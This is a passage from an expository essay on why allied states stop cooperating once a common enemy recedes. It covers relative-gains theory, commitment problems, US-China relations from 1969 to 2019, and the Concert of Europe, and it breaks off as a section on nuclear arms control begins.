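| Number of states | Average gain of the others | What the deal is worth to A | A accepts if |
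|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 − 4k | k is below 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 − k | k is below 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | always |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 + 0.5k | always |

With more than two states, A falls behind B but moves ahead of everyone outside the deal. Refusing the deal may not hold B back either, since B can offer the same terms to another state.

By this result, if two partners defeat a common enemy that was the third state, only two states remain and the limit on A's k drops from 2 to 0.5. A loses both the protection that made cooperation valuable and the rival it was overtaking. The defeat of Germany and Japan in 1945 had a somewhat similar effect, since it left the United States and the Soviet Union with mainly each other to worry about.

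However, simply counting states can mislead. A may fear only B, perhaps because B is a neighbour that has attacked it before. Gains over distant countries would then do little to reassure A, and the two-state limit would apply no matter how many other states there were.

### When a lead can be turned into force

Neither Grieco's formula nor Snidal's result explains where k comes from. Robert Powell, another political scientist, took up this question in articles published in 1991 and 1994. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains his reasoning with an analogy. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, but behave differently because their circumstances differ. Powell likewise assumed that states always want to increase their own gains, and concluded that a partner's larger gain threatens them when the partner could turn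 its advantage into force at an acceptable cost.

Suppose A and B can make their usual deal this year, worth 2 to A and 6 to B. Each also holds half of a territory that will yield 20 next year. They are equally strong now, but B's larger gain from the deal would give it a 70% chance of winning a war next year. The winner takes all 20, and fighting costs each side c.

- If c is 1, B can expect 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 from a war, so it will demand at least 13 of the 20. A gains 2 from the deal this year and loses at least 3 next year, so it refuses the deal.
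- If c is 6, B can expect only 8 from a war, which is less than the 10 it already has. A keeps its half and gains 2 from the deal, so it accepts.

A does not mind the gap for its own sake in either case. But an observer who explained A's choices with Grieco's formula would conclude that A's k was at least 0.5 when war would bring small losses and no more than 0.5 when it would bring large ones. How much a state seems to care about relative gains therefore depends on how dangerous its surroundings are.

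Powell's argument also suggests why k might rise when a threat recedes. While the enemy is strong, partners who fight each other risk losing to it, so c is high. After the enemy's defeat, c falls, and a lead that was harmless becomes a danger. In their study of winning coalitions, Phillips and Wolford reached a similar conclusion about victors whose defeated enemy was weak.

In later work, Powell (1996) linked the probability of war to the difference between what a state has and what it could expect to get by force. If the difference is small, the costs of fighting would exceed the gains. In the example, B holds 10 and could now expect 14 from war before costs, so it would gain from war only if c is below 4. A widening gap in power is therefore less dangerous if the division of benefits shifts to match it.

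The repeated-game argument for cooperation is also weaker when one side can use force decisively and at little loss to itself, because a betrayed partner may not survive to punish the traitor. According to the 2024 blog post, two sides are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma if one can eliminate the other.

Powell's condition shifts attention from the size of a rival's profit to its uses. American critics of trade with China, for instance, worry less about Chinese incomes than about the weapons those incomes might pay for. Brundage and Werner (2025) likewise say in *America First Meets Safety First* that American and Chinese interests in AI diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

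### The commitment problem under shifting power

When war does little damage, A's refusal hurts both sides. If they made the deal and kept sharing the territory equally, A would have 12 over the two years and B would have 16, instead of 10 each. B would gladly promise to ask for no more than half the territory, but next year it could get 13 by threatening war, and nobody could make it keep the promise.

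This commitment problem troubled the victors of 1945, but it can arise even when there is no conquered country to divide. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon made it one of his main explanations of war. He argued that two governments that know each other's strength exactly, and would both lose by fighting, may still fight if one cannot credibly promise not to use the strength it will have later.

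B might solve the problem by paying A in advance. If B hands over slightly more than 1 of its 6 now, A is slightly better off accepting the deal than refusing it, even though B will take 13 next year. This assumes that the payment doesn't change B's chance of winning. But if the lead made B certain to win, B would demand 19 and A would lose 9. The whole deal yields only 8, so B could not cover A's loss even by giving A all of it.

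Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found this mechanism behind several kinds of costly conflict that scholars had studied separately, including revolutions and civil wars. The danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms gradually, and the rising side can compensate the declining side for each small change.

Two governments may refuse the same deal for different reasons. One cares about the gap in gains for its own sake. It wants a more equal split and would refuse a deal that gave it 2 and its partner 6 even if the partner could never attack. The other has a commitment problem. It would accept that deal if it could rely on its partner's promise not to attack, so a strong outside guarantor could reassure it without changing the split.

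A government that only resents unequal deals and one that fears its partner's future strength may act differently when refusing a deal won't help. Suppose B is going to overtake A anyway because its population or industry is growing faster. If A only resents unequal deals, it has no deal to refuse, and it gains nothing from a costly war unless it hopes to reverse the trend. If A expects B to use its future strength against it, A may decide to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

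### Telling the causes of collapse apart

When a partnership breaks up soon after its enemy is beaten, the obvious explanation is the enemy's defeat, but a widening gap between the partners or a new opportunity to use force may have appeared at the same time. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Receding threat | Widening gap | New opportunity to use force |
|---|---|---|---|
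| What changes first | Both partners need each other less | One partner gains or grows faster than the other | An attack becomes cheaper or more likely to succeed |
| Who is likely to leave | Either partner | The one falling behind | The one that can strike, or the one that fears a strike |
| What its officials discuss beforehand | Whether cooperation is still worth its cost | The partner's share and rate of growth | Troops, weapons and surprise |
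| What might have kept it in | A new joint gain | A more equal split or a payment | Better defences or an outside guarantee |

The offers a partner turns down are especially informative. If a partner rejects an equal split, the gap in that deal cannot be its reason, because an equal split is worth the same in Grieco's formula whatever k is, though the partner may still worry about a gap that has opened elsewhere. Public complaints are less reliable, since a government that wants to leave for another reason can say the terms are unfair.

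A widening gap between the partners explains events in China in January 1941 better than a receding threat does. Japan was as dangerous as before, but the Communists had grown much stronger. Chiang's purge in Shanghai in 1927 looks more like a response to a new opportunity, because he had found new partners in the city and could still take the Communists by surprise. But the Communists were also growing quickly, so he may have wanted the purge because of their growth and been able to carry it out because of conditions in Shanghai.

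The end of the Second World War is a poor test of what makes partners worry about each other's gains, because three things changed within months: the Allies no longer needed each other against Germany, American and Soviet power outgrew everyone else's, and the United States became the only country with the atomic bomb.

Researchers can separate some of these causes with large samples. Leeds and Savun found that a reduced threat and a marked change in a member's share of world power each made an alliance more likely to end early. Both estimates come from the same model, so neither effect merely reflects the other. However, a change in power could break up an alliance because the weaker member resents the change or because it fears an attack, and the estimates can't show which. They also don't measure how much less an attacker stood to lose.

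One cause can trigger another, so the order of events is less conclusive here than it was for China in 1941. A receding threat may make it less dangerous for partners to fight each other, and they may then begin to quarrel over gains they had long ignored. Their letters and speeches would be full of complaints about unequal shares, even though the enemy's defeat had made those shares matter.

NATO's main enemy weakened after 1991, while the other two causes stayed mostly absent among its friendly members. The alliance's survival suggests that a receding threat damages cooperation much less when partners don't fear what the others could do with an advantage.

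## Finding a new reason to cooperate: the United States and China after the Soviet threat

The United States and China had far more to fear from each other than most NATO members did. They had fought each other in Korea in the 1950s and disagreed about who should govern Taiwan. Yet they worked together against the Soviet Union from the early 1970s, and after it collapsed in 1991 they kept cooperating for about 25 years, mostly on trade. Trade became a replacement purpose, a shared interest that takes over from a common threat as the reason to cooperate.

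In the repeated game, a new joint gain of 1.2 a year was enough to make up for the lost threat. Cooperation then depends on that gain and is in danger if the gain disappears. Cooperation can also fail while the gain continues, if the gain makes one partner strong enough to profit more from defecting. If that partner's payoff from defecting, T, rises from 5 to 7.4, the threshold for w is (7.4 − 4.2)/(7.4 − 1), or 0.5. This is as high as it would be without the new gain, although both partners still collect the extra 1.2.

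### The alignment against Moscow

In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Chinese leaders feared a wider Soviet attack. Richard Nixon already wanted better relations with China, and Time's *The China Connection*, on the memoirs of his adviser Henry Kissinger, describes the clashes as Nixon's opportunity. According to the State Department's documentary history of the period, few American officials expected a major war between the Soviet Union and China. By early 1971 the Americans were exaggerating the Soviet threat to encourage China to seek closer relations with the United States.

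Kissinger travelled secretly to Beijing through Pakistan in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The visit produced the Shanghai Communiqué, in which both governments opposed any country's attempt to dominate Asia and the Pacific. They mainly meant the Soviet Union. Kissinger gave the Chinese details of Soviet military deployments and kept them informed about his arms talks with Moscow.

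Winston Lord, an aide on the trip, told ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats, that Kissinger wanted the opening "primarily because of the Soviet dimension". Nixon and Kissinger also hoped China would help them end the Vietnam War, but it did little. When they asked China to help prevent the possible execution of American prisoners, it replied that its position was "total non-interference". Kissinger did not expect a lasting friendship either. Just before Nixon's trip, he told the president that the Chinese were more dangerous than the Russians "over an historical period".

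In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, ended official relations with Taiwan and gave notice that it would end their defence treaty. After the Americans lost their listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there, China let them set up stations in its far west to monitor Soviet missile tests. In the 1980s Washington also sold China weapons and military technology. Aaron Friedberg's *Getting China Wrong* quotes a 1981 State Department memorandum saying that a weak China would serve only America's adversaries. While the Soviet Union was the main danger, Washington found a stronger China useful and had little reason to worry about its faster growth.

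### Taiwan and a fading enemy

In 1972 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told Nixon that his country had left the Taiwan question open for 22 years and could let it wait longer. But according to the political scientist Robert Ross, China never found the American position acceptable, and the two governments had to keep negotiating over Taiwan to protect their cooperation against Moscow.

The dispute nearly broke the relationship in 1981 and 1982, when China threatened to downgrade relations over American arms sales to Taiwan. The common threat was still present, as Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. In August 1982 the United States promised to reduce the sales gradually but set no end date.

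By the end of that year Chinese leaders saw the Soviet threat as less pressing than they had in the late 1970s. Yet Ross found in *China Learns to Compromise* (1991) that U.S.-China relations expanded with remarkably few challenges from late 1983 until June 1989, which suggests that cooperation did not depend on the threat alone.

By then, China had another reason to cooperate. Its leader, Deng Xiaoping, was opening the economy, and a Wilson Center essay calls cooperation with the United States the cornerstone of his plan. Chinese leaders still distrusted Moscow, so the old reason remained, but at least on the Chinese side, the new one was taking hold years before the Soviet collapse.

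### What cooled relations after 1989

American officials worried that they were losing their own reason to cooperate with China. In February 1989 Secretary of State James Baker warned the new president, George H. W. Bush, about a coming visit to Beijing by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Baker thought the visit could suggest that the "strategic underpinning" of American relations with China was eroding, according to *New Documents Reveal U.S. Perceptions of 1989 Chinese Political Crisis* (Evans, 2001). The US Navy scheduled a port call in Shanghai for May, the month of Gorbachev's visit, to draw attention away from him. The ships arrived as China's leaders were declaring martial law against protesters in Beijing. The American ambassador, James Lilley, later described the port call as a throwback to the days when "common Soviet bashing was in vogue".

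On the night of 3 June Chinese troops fought their way into central Beijing, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Bush suspended military sales and banned high-level contacts, but within a month he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to see Deng. Deng blamed the Americans for the unrest and said it was up to them to "untie the knot".

Moore (2014) argues in *The Difference a Day Makes* that the Tiananmen killings, rather than the Soviet collapse, were the key to the end of the "tacit alliance", because they turned trusted friends into distrustful adversaries for a time. The timing supports his argument, since relations were expanding until June 1989 and by mid-1991 had reached their lowest point in almost twenty years, while the Soviet Union still existed.

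But the threat had begun to fade well before the Soviet Union broke up, and this affected how Americans reacted to the killings. Nixon visited in 1972 even though China was still in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies of communism. Friedberg finds that American policymakers generally played down Chinese repression for as long as the Cold War lasted. Evans writes that in 1989 many members of Congress thought better relations with Moscow had made China less important, which made its human rights record harder to overlook. Live satellite news coverage of the protests may also account for part of the difference.

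Bush was more reluctant than Congress to punish China. In ChinaFile's *The Other Tiananmen Papers*, the journalist James Mann argues that Bush and Scowcroft still saw the Soviet Union in Cold War terms and clung to the old partnership against it. Scowcroft did remind Deng that both countries had benefited "strategically with respect to the Soviet Union". If Mann is right, the people who wanted to punish China were those who thought the Soviet threat was fading.

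A former National Security Council official who commented on the same documents reads them differently. In the official's view, Bush believed that the relationship was good for the United States and did not argue that he needed China to balance Soviet power. Bush's later conduct suggests that the Soviet threat was at most part of his motive. He was still vetoing bills to restrict China's trade status in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

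That September Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, despite the promise of 1982. Ronald Reagan had refused to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter ten years earlier, when he wanted Chinese help against Moscow. Bush now had less to lose by angering Beijing, but he was also campaigning for re-election, and the planes were built in Texas. China had meanwhile started buying advanced fighters from Russia, which increased the danger to Taiwan. Because Bush had several motives, the sale is weak evidence about the effect of losing the common enemy.

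Military cooperation between the United States and China never recovered from the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The United States did not resume arms sales to China, although trade soon grew far beyond its earlier level. If outrage at the killings had been the only cause of the cooling, arms sales might have resumed as the outrage faded, though American sanctions law also stood in the way. Most likely, the killings determined when the partnership broke down, and with the Soviet threat gone, the two countries had little reason to rebuild its military side.

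Deng refused to let the break become complete. *Avoiding the Limelight* (2021), a chapter based on Chinese sources, describes how conservatives in the leadership blamed the United States for all of China's troubles and were willing to break off relations. Deng wanted to "keep the US door open" without appearing soft. His position makes sense if he expected more from American markets and technology than from American help against Moscow.

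### Trade takes over

American trade with China rose from about $6.3 billion in 1984 to an estimated $40 billion in 1993, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*. This trade depended on most-favoured-nation status, which, despite the name, means the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges most of its trading partners. The president had to renew China's status every year, which gave Congress a regular chance to object.

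As a candidate, Bill Clinton had attacked Bush's policy. In May of his first year in office, Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that the next renewal of China's trade status would depend on "significant progress" on human rights. His order covered political prisoners, Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, and prison labour. A year later Clinton (1994), in *The President's News Conference*, conceded that China had not made overall significant progress in all these areas. He renewed its trade status anyway and separated future renewals from human rights, though he kept the 1989 sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

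Clinton said that exports to China supported over 150,000 American jobs and that he needed China's cooperation to keep nuclear weapons out of Korea. He also doubted that the threat could work, because no other country had joined it and he thought no government would want to appear to give in to foreign pressure. He denied bowing to big business when a reporter asked, though American companies had lobbied him, as The Independent reported at the time. Trade had become valuable enough that Washington gave up a demand rather than risk losing that trade, much as it had kept quiet about repression to preserve the alignment against Moscow.

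Annual renewal still left companies uncertain, because Congress could raise tariffs after they had built factories in China. In 2000 Congress voted to make China's ordinary trade status permanent, and in December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization, which sets and enforces trade rules. Permanent status made the American promise of low tariffs more believable. But Washington lost its yearly chance to threaten China with higher tariffs, and critics such as Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress, had opposed the change for that reason.

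### Why Washington accepted China's faster growth

Measured at market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about 6% the size of America's in 1990 to more than 60% in 2017. American cooperation with China in this period is hard to explain with the theory that states refuse deals from which their rivals gain more. After 1991 the United States no longer needed China against Moscow, and China was the country most likely to become its next great rival. Grieco's formula can account for American policy if k, the weight a state puts on the gap in gains, was low, but this explanation needs separate evidence that k was low.

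The Foreign Service Journal (2005) notes that policymakers in the executive branch and Congress were confident in American power after the Soviet collapse. In 1996, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, Clinton sent two aircraft carriers and China stopped. Americans could reasonably think that China was not able to use its growing wealth against them. By Powell's argument, a government that believed this had little reason, for a while, to worry about China gaining more than the United States.

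China could also trade with other countries. In *What Went Wrong?* (Steinberg 2020), James Steinberg, a senior official under both Clinton and Barack Obama, argued that if Washington had refused to trade with China on ordinary terms, other countries' exporters would have taken the business, and that Japan and Germany had strong reasons not to join a boycott. This fits Snidal's point that refusing a deal does little to hold back a partner that can make it with someone else. Steinberg had helped to make the policy he was assessing, but Clinton's complaint in 1994 that no other country would join him supports this part of the argument.

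Many Americans also hoped that trade would make China freer, and its strength therefore less dangerous. Clinton predicted in 2000 that membership of the World Trade Organization would move China "faster and further in the right direction". People disagree about how much the policy depended on this hope. CNAS, a Washington think tank, claimed in *Trump's NSS takes a harder line on China* (2017) that every president since Nixon had assumed engagement would transform China. Steinberg cites the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that most supporters hoped for liberalisation but did not base the policy on it. The 1994 decision counts against CNAS's claim, since Clinton renewed China's trade status just after finding too little progress, but he could also have done so because he expected change to take decades.

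The policy survived under presidents of both parties partly because companies that had invested in China kept lobbying to protect it. But business interests cannot explain why officials with no money in China found the security gap tolerable. The better explanation is that they saw little danger from China, because it also predicts that American tolerance would decline as China's armed forces caught up.

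### The turn to competition

Steinberg describes an unwritten understanding in these years that the United States would welcome China's rise and not try to overthrow its Communist government, and that China would not challenge American dominance in East Asia. It was reasonably stable while China was much weaker. As China grew, some of its officers and scholars asked why China should still defer to the United States, and Americans became more anxious about Chinese intentions.

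The anxiety grew over more than a decade. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the existing order, trying to adapt the understanding between the two countries to a stronger China. In 2012 the United States helped arrange for China and the Philippines to withdraw their ships from Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both claimed. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships stayed. Steinberg says the episode has influenced American debate about China ever since, although the participants dispute some of the facts.

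In December 2017 Donald Trump's National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist power" and said the old policy had rested on the largely false premise that including rivals in institutions and commerce would make them trustworthy. Brookings' *Was pre-Trump U.S. policy towards China based on "false" premises?* replied that officials had always expected both cooperation and competition. It listed results beyond trade, including China's tighter controls on the export of dangerous weapons. If Brookings is right, the strategy was wrong about why Washington had cooperated, but it could still have been right that China had become more dangerous.

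Trade between the two countries was larger in 2017 than ever before, so the new reason to cooperate had not disappeared. The change looks more like the rise in T, with China now strong enough to gain from defying the United States. But many Americans also saw less benefit in trade than before, because factory workers had lost jobs and companies complained that China forced them to move production there. Trump had won office partly on these grievances, so fear of Chinese power cannot be the whole explanation. Steinberg doubts that a tougher bargain in 2000 would have saved many of the jobs, because American manufacturing employment was already falling.

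Starting in 2018, the United States and China imposed tariffs on most of each other's goods. By autumn 2019, China had offered some new concessions but still refused to make dramatic changes.

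## Restraint that enforces itself: the Concert of Europe

Trade gave the United States and China a reason to cooperate, but it also helped make China strong enough to defy Washington. A settlement is safer if it is self-enforcing, with each party doing better by keeping it than by breaking it even without an outside enforcer. Among great powers, this usually means that the others would resist a breach and that each prefers the settlement to a general war. The Concert of Europe may have been such a settlement, although its founders nearly went to war with each other while making it.

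### How other states' interests protect a border

Suppose a state could seize a province worth 10 to it. If another power resists, the attacker has a 30% chance of winning and loses 6 in the war either way. Attacking is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 6 = −3 on average, so a state that expects resistance does not attack.

Whether other powers resist depends on how much they would lose if the province fell. Suppose a power that resists loses 4 in the fighting and succeeds 70% of the time. A power that would lose 10 if the province fell expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3 by resisting, so it fights. A power that would lose only 3 stays out, because its expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 4 = −1.9.

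Slantchev (2005) argues in *Territory and Commitment* that the peacemakers of 1815 drew Europe's borders so that any important change would hurt some group of powers strong enough to prevent it. They also gave the strongest powers enough to keep them content. Nobody had to defend the settlement out of duty. British delegates wrote in 1818 that any state could resent a breach of the treaties, but that the treaties did not oblige any state to act.

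### The quarrel over Poland and Saxony

In the autumn of 1814, with Napoleon in exile on Elba, the victors met in Vienna to redraw Europe's borders. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted most of Poland, which his army already occupied, and supported Prussia's claim to Saxony. Austria and Britain opposed both demands. Alexander told the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, that he had 200,000 men in Poland and added, "Let them drive me out if they can!"

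By early December Austria and Britain had given way over Poland, but they still refused to let Prussia take Saxony. On 3 January 1815 they signed a secret treaty with France, which they had just defeated, against Prussia and Russia, which backed it. Alexander already had what he wanted and would not risk a war for a weaker ally. He joined the others in pressing Prussia to accept less than half of what it had demanded in Saxony, with land on the Rhine as compensation. France had gained a seat among the powers that made the main decisions.

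Riker expected this kind of quarrel among winners. But the victors settled it before Napoleon escaped from Elba in late February, so fear of his return cannot explain the settlement. Russia's satisfaction and the resistance to Prussia explain it better.

Napoleon's return did change what the powers could expect of one another. The coalition reassembled at once and beat him at Waterloo in June. Slantchev argues that this made the threat of joint action against France believable. The second peace was harsher than the first. France returned to its 1790 borders, owed 700 million francs and had to support an occupying army.

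Prussia and several smaller states wanted to take much more from France. Alexander objected, Davis explains, partly because the threat from a still dangerous France would hold his allies together and keep Austria and Prussia from pursuing separate policies in central Europe. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, doubted that all the allies would fight to defend annexed French provinces, so he preferred terms that every power would support.

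### The congresses

On 20 November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Quadruple Alliance, renewing their promise to act together against France and agreeing to meet periodically to discuss the peace of Europe. The encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls the clause on meetings "a slender thread on which to weave a century's diplomacy". *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes 2017) points out that the Concert never had a permanent staff, and its members wrote down almost nothing about its procedures.

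At the first congress, held at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the four allies ended the occupation of France early and admitted it to their meetings. They also renewed their alliance against France, informing the French government but not the public. France now had a respected place in the system, and its government knew the allies would oppose any attempt to overturn that system.

Britain began to pull away in 1820, after revolutions in Spain and Naples. Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau that they could intervene where a revolution threatened the stability of Europe. Castlereagh accepted that Austria had a legitimate interest in Naples but rejected a general right to intervene. In 1822 the congress of Verona backed a French invasion of Spain to restore the king's power. George Canning, who had just succeeded Castlereagh, joked that conferences were useless when the powers agreed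 and dangerous when they didn't.

Verona was the last of the regular congresses, but the powers went on holding conferences about particular disputes.

### Belgium and Syria

The peacemakers of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. In 1830 the Belgians revolted. Tsar Nicholas I, Alexander's successor, mobilised troops to help the Dutch king, but they would have had to cross Prussia. France warned that it would resist an intervention, and Prussia refused to risk a war. The Tsar soon needed his army to put down a revolt in Warsaw.

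France was also tempted, since a friendly or annexed Belgium would have improved its position in the north. But its new king, Louis-Philippe, turned down a Belgian proposal to put his second son on the throne. The five powers met in London and promised not to seek "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence" in Belgium. When the Dutch invaded in August 1831, French troops drove them out. France then sought a small adjustment of the border, but gave up when Britain objected, and its troops went home.

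Belgium became independent and neutral. Jervis notes that the powers put promises not to seek territory in many treaties, including the one on Greek independence, perhaps so often that they became a ritual. The promise held in Belgium's case, but the British objection shows that France was still interested in gaining territory.

France tested the others more seriously in 1840, when it supported Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, who had taken Syria from the Ottoman sultan. The four wartime allies could still act together against France twenty-five years after Waterloo, and they signed an agreement against Mehemet Ali without it. France mobilised nearly half a million men, but Louis-Philippe decided that the threat of war had failed and forced out his chief minister, Adolphe Thiers. France then accepted the allies' terms in practice and rejoined them in a treaty the next year.

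### The Crimean War

The peacemakers had left the Ottoman Empire, overseas colonies and maritime law out of the settlement. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, counts the separation of Europe from outside quarrels among the Concert's strengths, because the powers could compete abroad without fighting in Europe. Slantchev considers it a flaw, because Britain and Russia, the two strongest powers, could come into conflict over Ottoman territory. The separation worked for almost forty years, until a quarrel over the Ottoman Empire ended the long peace.

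Russian troops entered Ottoman territory in July 1853, after a dispute over the rights of Christians there, and in March 1854 France and Britain joined the war against Russia. Russia had recently helped Austria against a Hungarian revolt, but Austria pressed it to withdraw from the provinces it had occupied on the Danube. The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy on the Black Sea. Russia now wanted to change the settlement, because it had lost a war to two of its partners and been abandoned by a third.

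In the example of the province, suppose the resisting power loses Russia's help, which raises the attacker's chance of winning from 30% to 70%. Attacking is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 even if someone resists. The power that used to resist would now get 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 by resisting, so it no longer does. The border loses its protection even though every power values the province as much as before.

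Slantchev finds a similar change in two crises over Schleswig, a duchy that Denmark was trying to absorb and many Germans claimed. In 1848 Russia, with British and French support, warned Prussia off, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 Russia stood aside, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out. The comparison is imperfect because Austria fought beside Prussia only in 1864, when Prussia also had a much bolder leader, Otto von Bismarck. Still, France had already fought Austria in Italy in 1859, and Prussia went on to defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

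### Five explanations

Scholars disagree about whether the powers held back for so long and, if they did, why. Jennifer Mitzen, in *Power in Concert*, stresses the effect of public promises. Korina Kagan and Matthew Rendall each studied the powers' dealings over the Ottoman Empire and found less cooperation than the Concert's admirers suppose.

| Scholar | Why the powers held back | What would count against this |
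|---|---|---|
| Jervis | They had fought a state that tried to dominate Europe and dreaded another such war | Similar wars that produced no concert |
| Schroeder | The rules of politics had changed and left less room for conquest | Powers exploiting weak rivals whenever it was safe |
| Slantchev | Some were content with their territory, and the others expected resistance | A content power seeking new borders, or changes that nobody resisted |
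| Mitzen | They had made joint promises in public and had to seem consistent | Powers dropping such promises as soon as they became inconvenient |
| Kagan and Rendall | They held back less than others claim, and mostly out of self-interest or because of one ruler's character | Several rulers passing up safe gains |

Jervis's explanation has trouble with the two world wars, since neither led to a lasting concert. He attributes the first failure to the withdrawal of the United States and Russia, and the second to the division of Germany, nuclear weapons and the presence of only two main powers. These explanations are reasonable, but he admits that the American withdrawal lies outside his theory. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, also objects that Jervis based his definition on the Concert of Europe. If a concert can only follow a great war, nobody could build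 one to prevent such a war.

Schroeder offers a stronger objection. The wars that ended in 1648, 1713–14 and 1763 also left behind exhaustion and fear of revolution, and many statesmen then wanted a lasting peace but did not get one. He concludes that the leaders of 1815 worked under rules that guaranteed the status and security of every great power, though they were not much more peaceful than earlier leaders.

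His evidence includes a rough count of battle deaths, 1,858,000 between 1715 and 1792 and 635,000 between 1815 and 1914. Adjusted for population and the number of years, the earlier rate was seven or eight times as high. He also argues that the Crimean War would have been expected to spread across Europe, but Sardinia-Piedmont was the only neutral that joined. Lord Palmerston, who became British prime minister during the war, wanted to take a great deal of territory from Russia but could not persuade even his own cabinet.

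The figures show that Europe became more peaceful, but not why. In later work Schroeder argued that statesmen had learned new standards of conduct from the Napoleonic Wars. Slantchev replies that this assumes a change in attitudes without explaining it, and that Russia took Poland in 1815 by right of conquest. Governments also returned to war soon after 1856. In Schroeder's favour, the wars that followed were short, and Bismarck needed four years to arrange the one he wanted with Austria.

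Slantchev states in advance what would prove his theory wrong. If Britain or Russia had tried to redraw Europe's borders, that power could not have been as content as he claims. If Russia had failed to get what it wanted at Vienna, he would be inferring its satisfaction only from its later good behaviour. If France or Prussia had made gains unopposed, borders would have mattered less than he thinks. Belgium and Syria fit his theory, since France backed down in both cases when others resisted.

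Kraków fits Slantchev's theory less well. In 1846 Austria, with the consent of Russia and Prussia, annexed the city, which the Vienna settlement had made a free state. Britain and France only protested. Slantchev could answer that one small city did not change anyone's incentives. But a defender could excuse any breach this way unless the theory specifies beforehand which changes matter.

Greece is another difficulty, because Russia held back there when nobody could have stopped it. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Russia had the largest army in Europe, with about 800,000 men in 1816 compared with Austria's 220,000. Alexander still refused to attack without his allies' approval. Slantchev thinks he valued the European settlement more than anything he could take from the sultan, while Rendall puts more weight on his unusual personality. Nicholas, who succeeded Alexander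 in 1825, was at war with the Ottomans by 1828, which seems to support Rendall. But Nicholas also stopped short of destroying the Ottoman Empire, and he accepted an independent Greece under a king from outside the ruling families of Russia, Britain and France. Alexander's character may explain how long Russia waited, but it does not explain Nicholas's moderation.

Mitzen raises a different objection to the idea that territory kept the peace. As Lascurettes quotes her, the leaders "intended to manage Europe together" rather than rely on the new borders, so they renewed their alliance and agreed to consult one another. She argues that a public joint commitment makes it harder for governments to change course, though she accepts that this does not always work.

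The peace of 1713, after the defeat of Louis XIV of France, suggests that meetings alone do not keep the peace. The victors also formed a Quadruple Alliance, held conferences and quickly readmitted France. Yet the great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814, according to figures that Slantchev takes from Kalevi Holsti. Europe then had hundreds of small German states for larger neighbours to fight over, while the peacemakers at Vienna left only 38. This difference supports Slantchev's argument more than Mitzen's. But public promises may have affected how the powers handled Belgium, where Britain could hold France to a clear promise.

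Deterrence explains the restraint of France and Prussia fairly well, but Russia, the strongest power, stayed within limits mainly because it liked the settlement. The Concert's security therefore depended on Russia remaining satisfied.

### Whether the threat had receded

The Concert is an imperfect test of cooperation without a common enemy, because France was contained but stayed powerful. For decades after 1815, Prussia kept most of its army on the Rhine, Austria kept most of its army in northern Italy, and British naval planners prepared only for war with France. By 1854, however, Britain was fighting beside France, so fear of France no longer held the old coalition together.

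Fear of revolution partly replaced fear of Napoleon. Leaders remembered that the French Revolution had led to more than twenty years of war. Müller, in *The Concert of Europe*, argues that unrest in small countries also tended to draw in the large ones, which then clashed over influence there. Jervis argues that fear of revolution restrained France too, because its kings could overturn the settlement only by fighting a huge war, and raising the army for it would have required the kind of revolutionary government they feared.

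But fear of revolution also divided the powers. It drew Austria, Prussia and Russia together, while Britain, which was less worried, refused to join them in putting down revolts. The revolutions of 1848 are a better test of how much this fear mattered. They destroyed much of the conservative solidarity among the eastern monarchies. Since they still ended without a war between great powers or a change in any international border, as Schroeder points out, something besides shared conservatism was restraining the powers.

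Fear of another great war is harder to measure. The Crimean War came 39 years after Waterloo, which fits Jervis's point about fading memories. But remembering the Napoleonic Wars did not make Palmerston cautious. He had joined the British government in 1809, and he pushed hardest to widen the Crimean War.

How long restraint lasted depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Last year | Years after 1815 |
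|---|---|---|
| Regular congresses | 1822 | 7 |
| Joint action by the four victors against France | 1840–41 | about 25 |
| No war between great powers | 1854 | 39 |
| Main borders of the settlement, apart from Belgium | 1859 | 44 |

Schroeder thinks some of the habits formed in 1815 lasted, in weakened form, until about 1900, though he notes that most historians see harmony fading from about 1820. Both views can be right, because the powers continued to show restraint long after they stopped meeting regularly. Peace outlasted the congresses by 32 years, so they cannot have been indispensable, although the later conferences served some of the same purposes.

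## A shared danger with no enemy: arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

The powers of 1815 feared another great war, but they also had France to watch. After 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union shared the danger of a nuclear war with each other, not a threat from an outside enemy. They could not eliminate that danger together, because each side relied for its protection on the weapons that frightened the other. They could limit it, come to believe it was smaller, or stop thinking about it.

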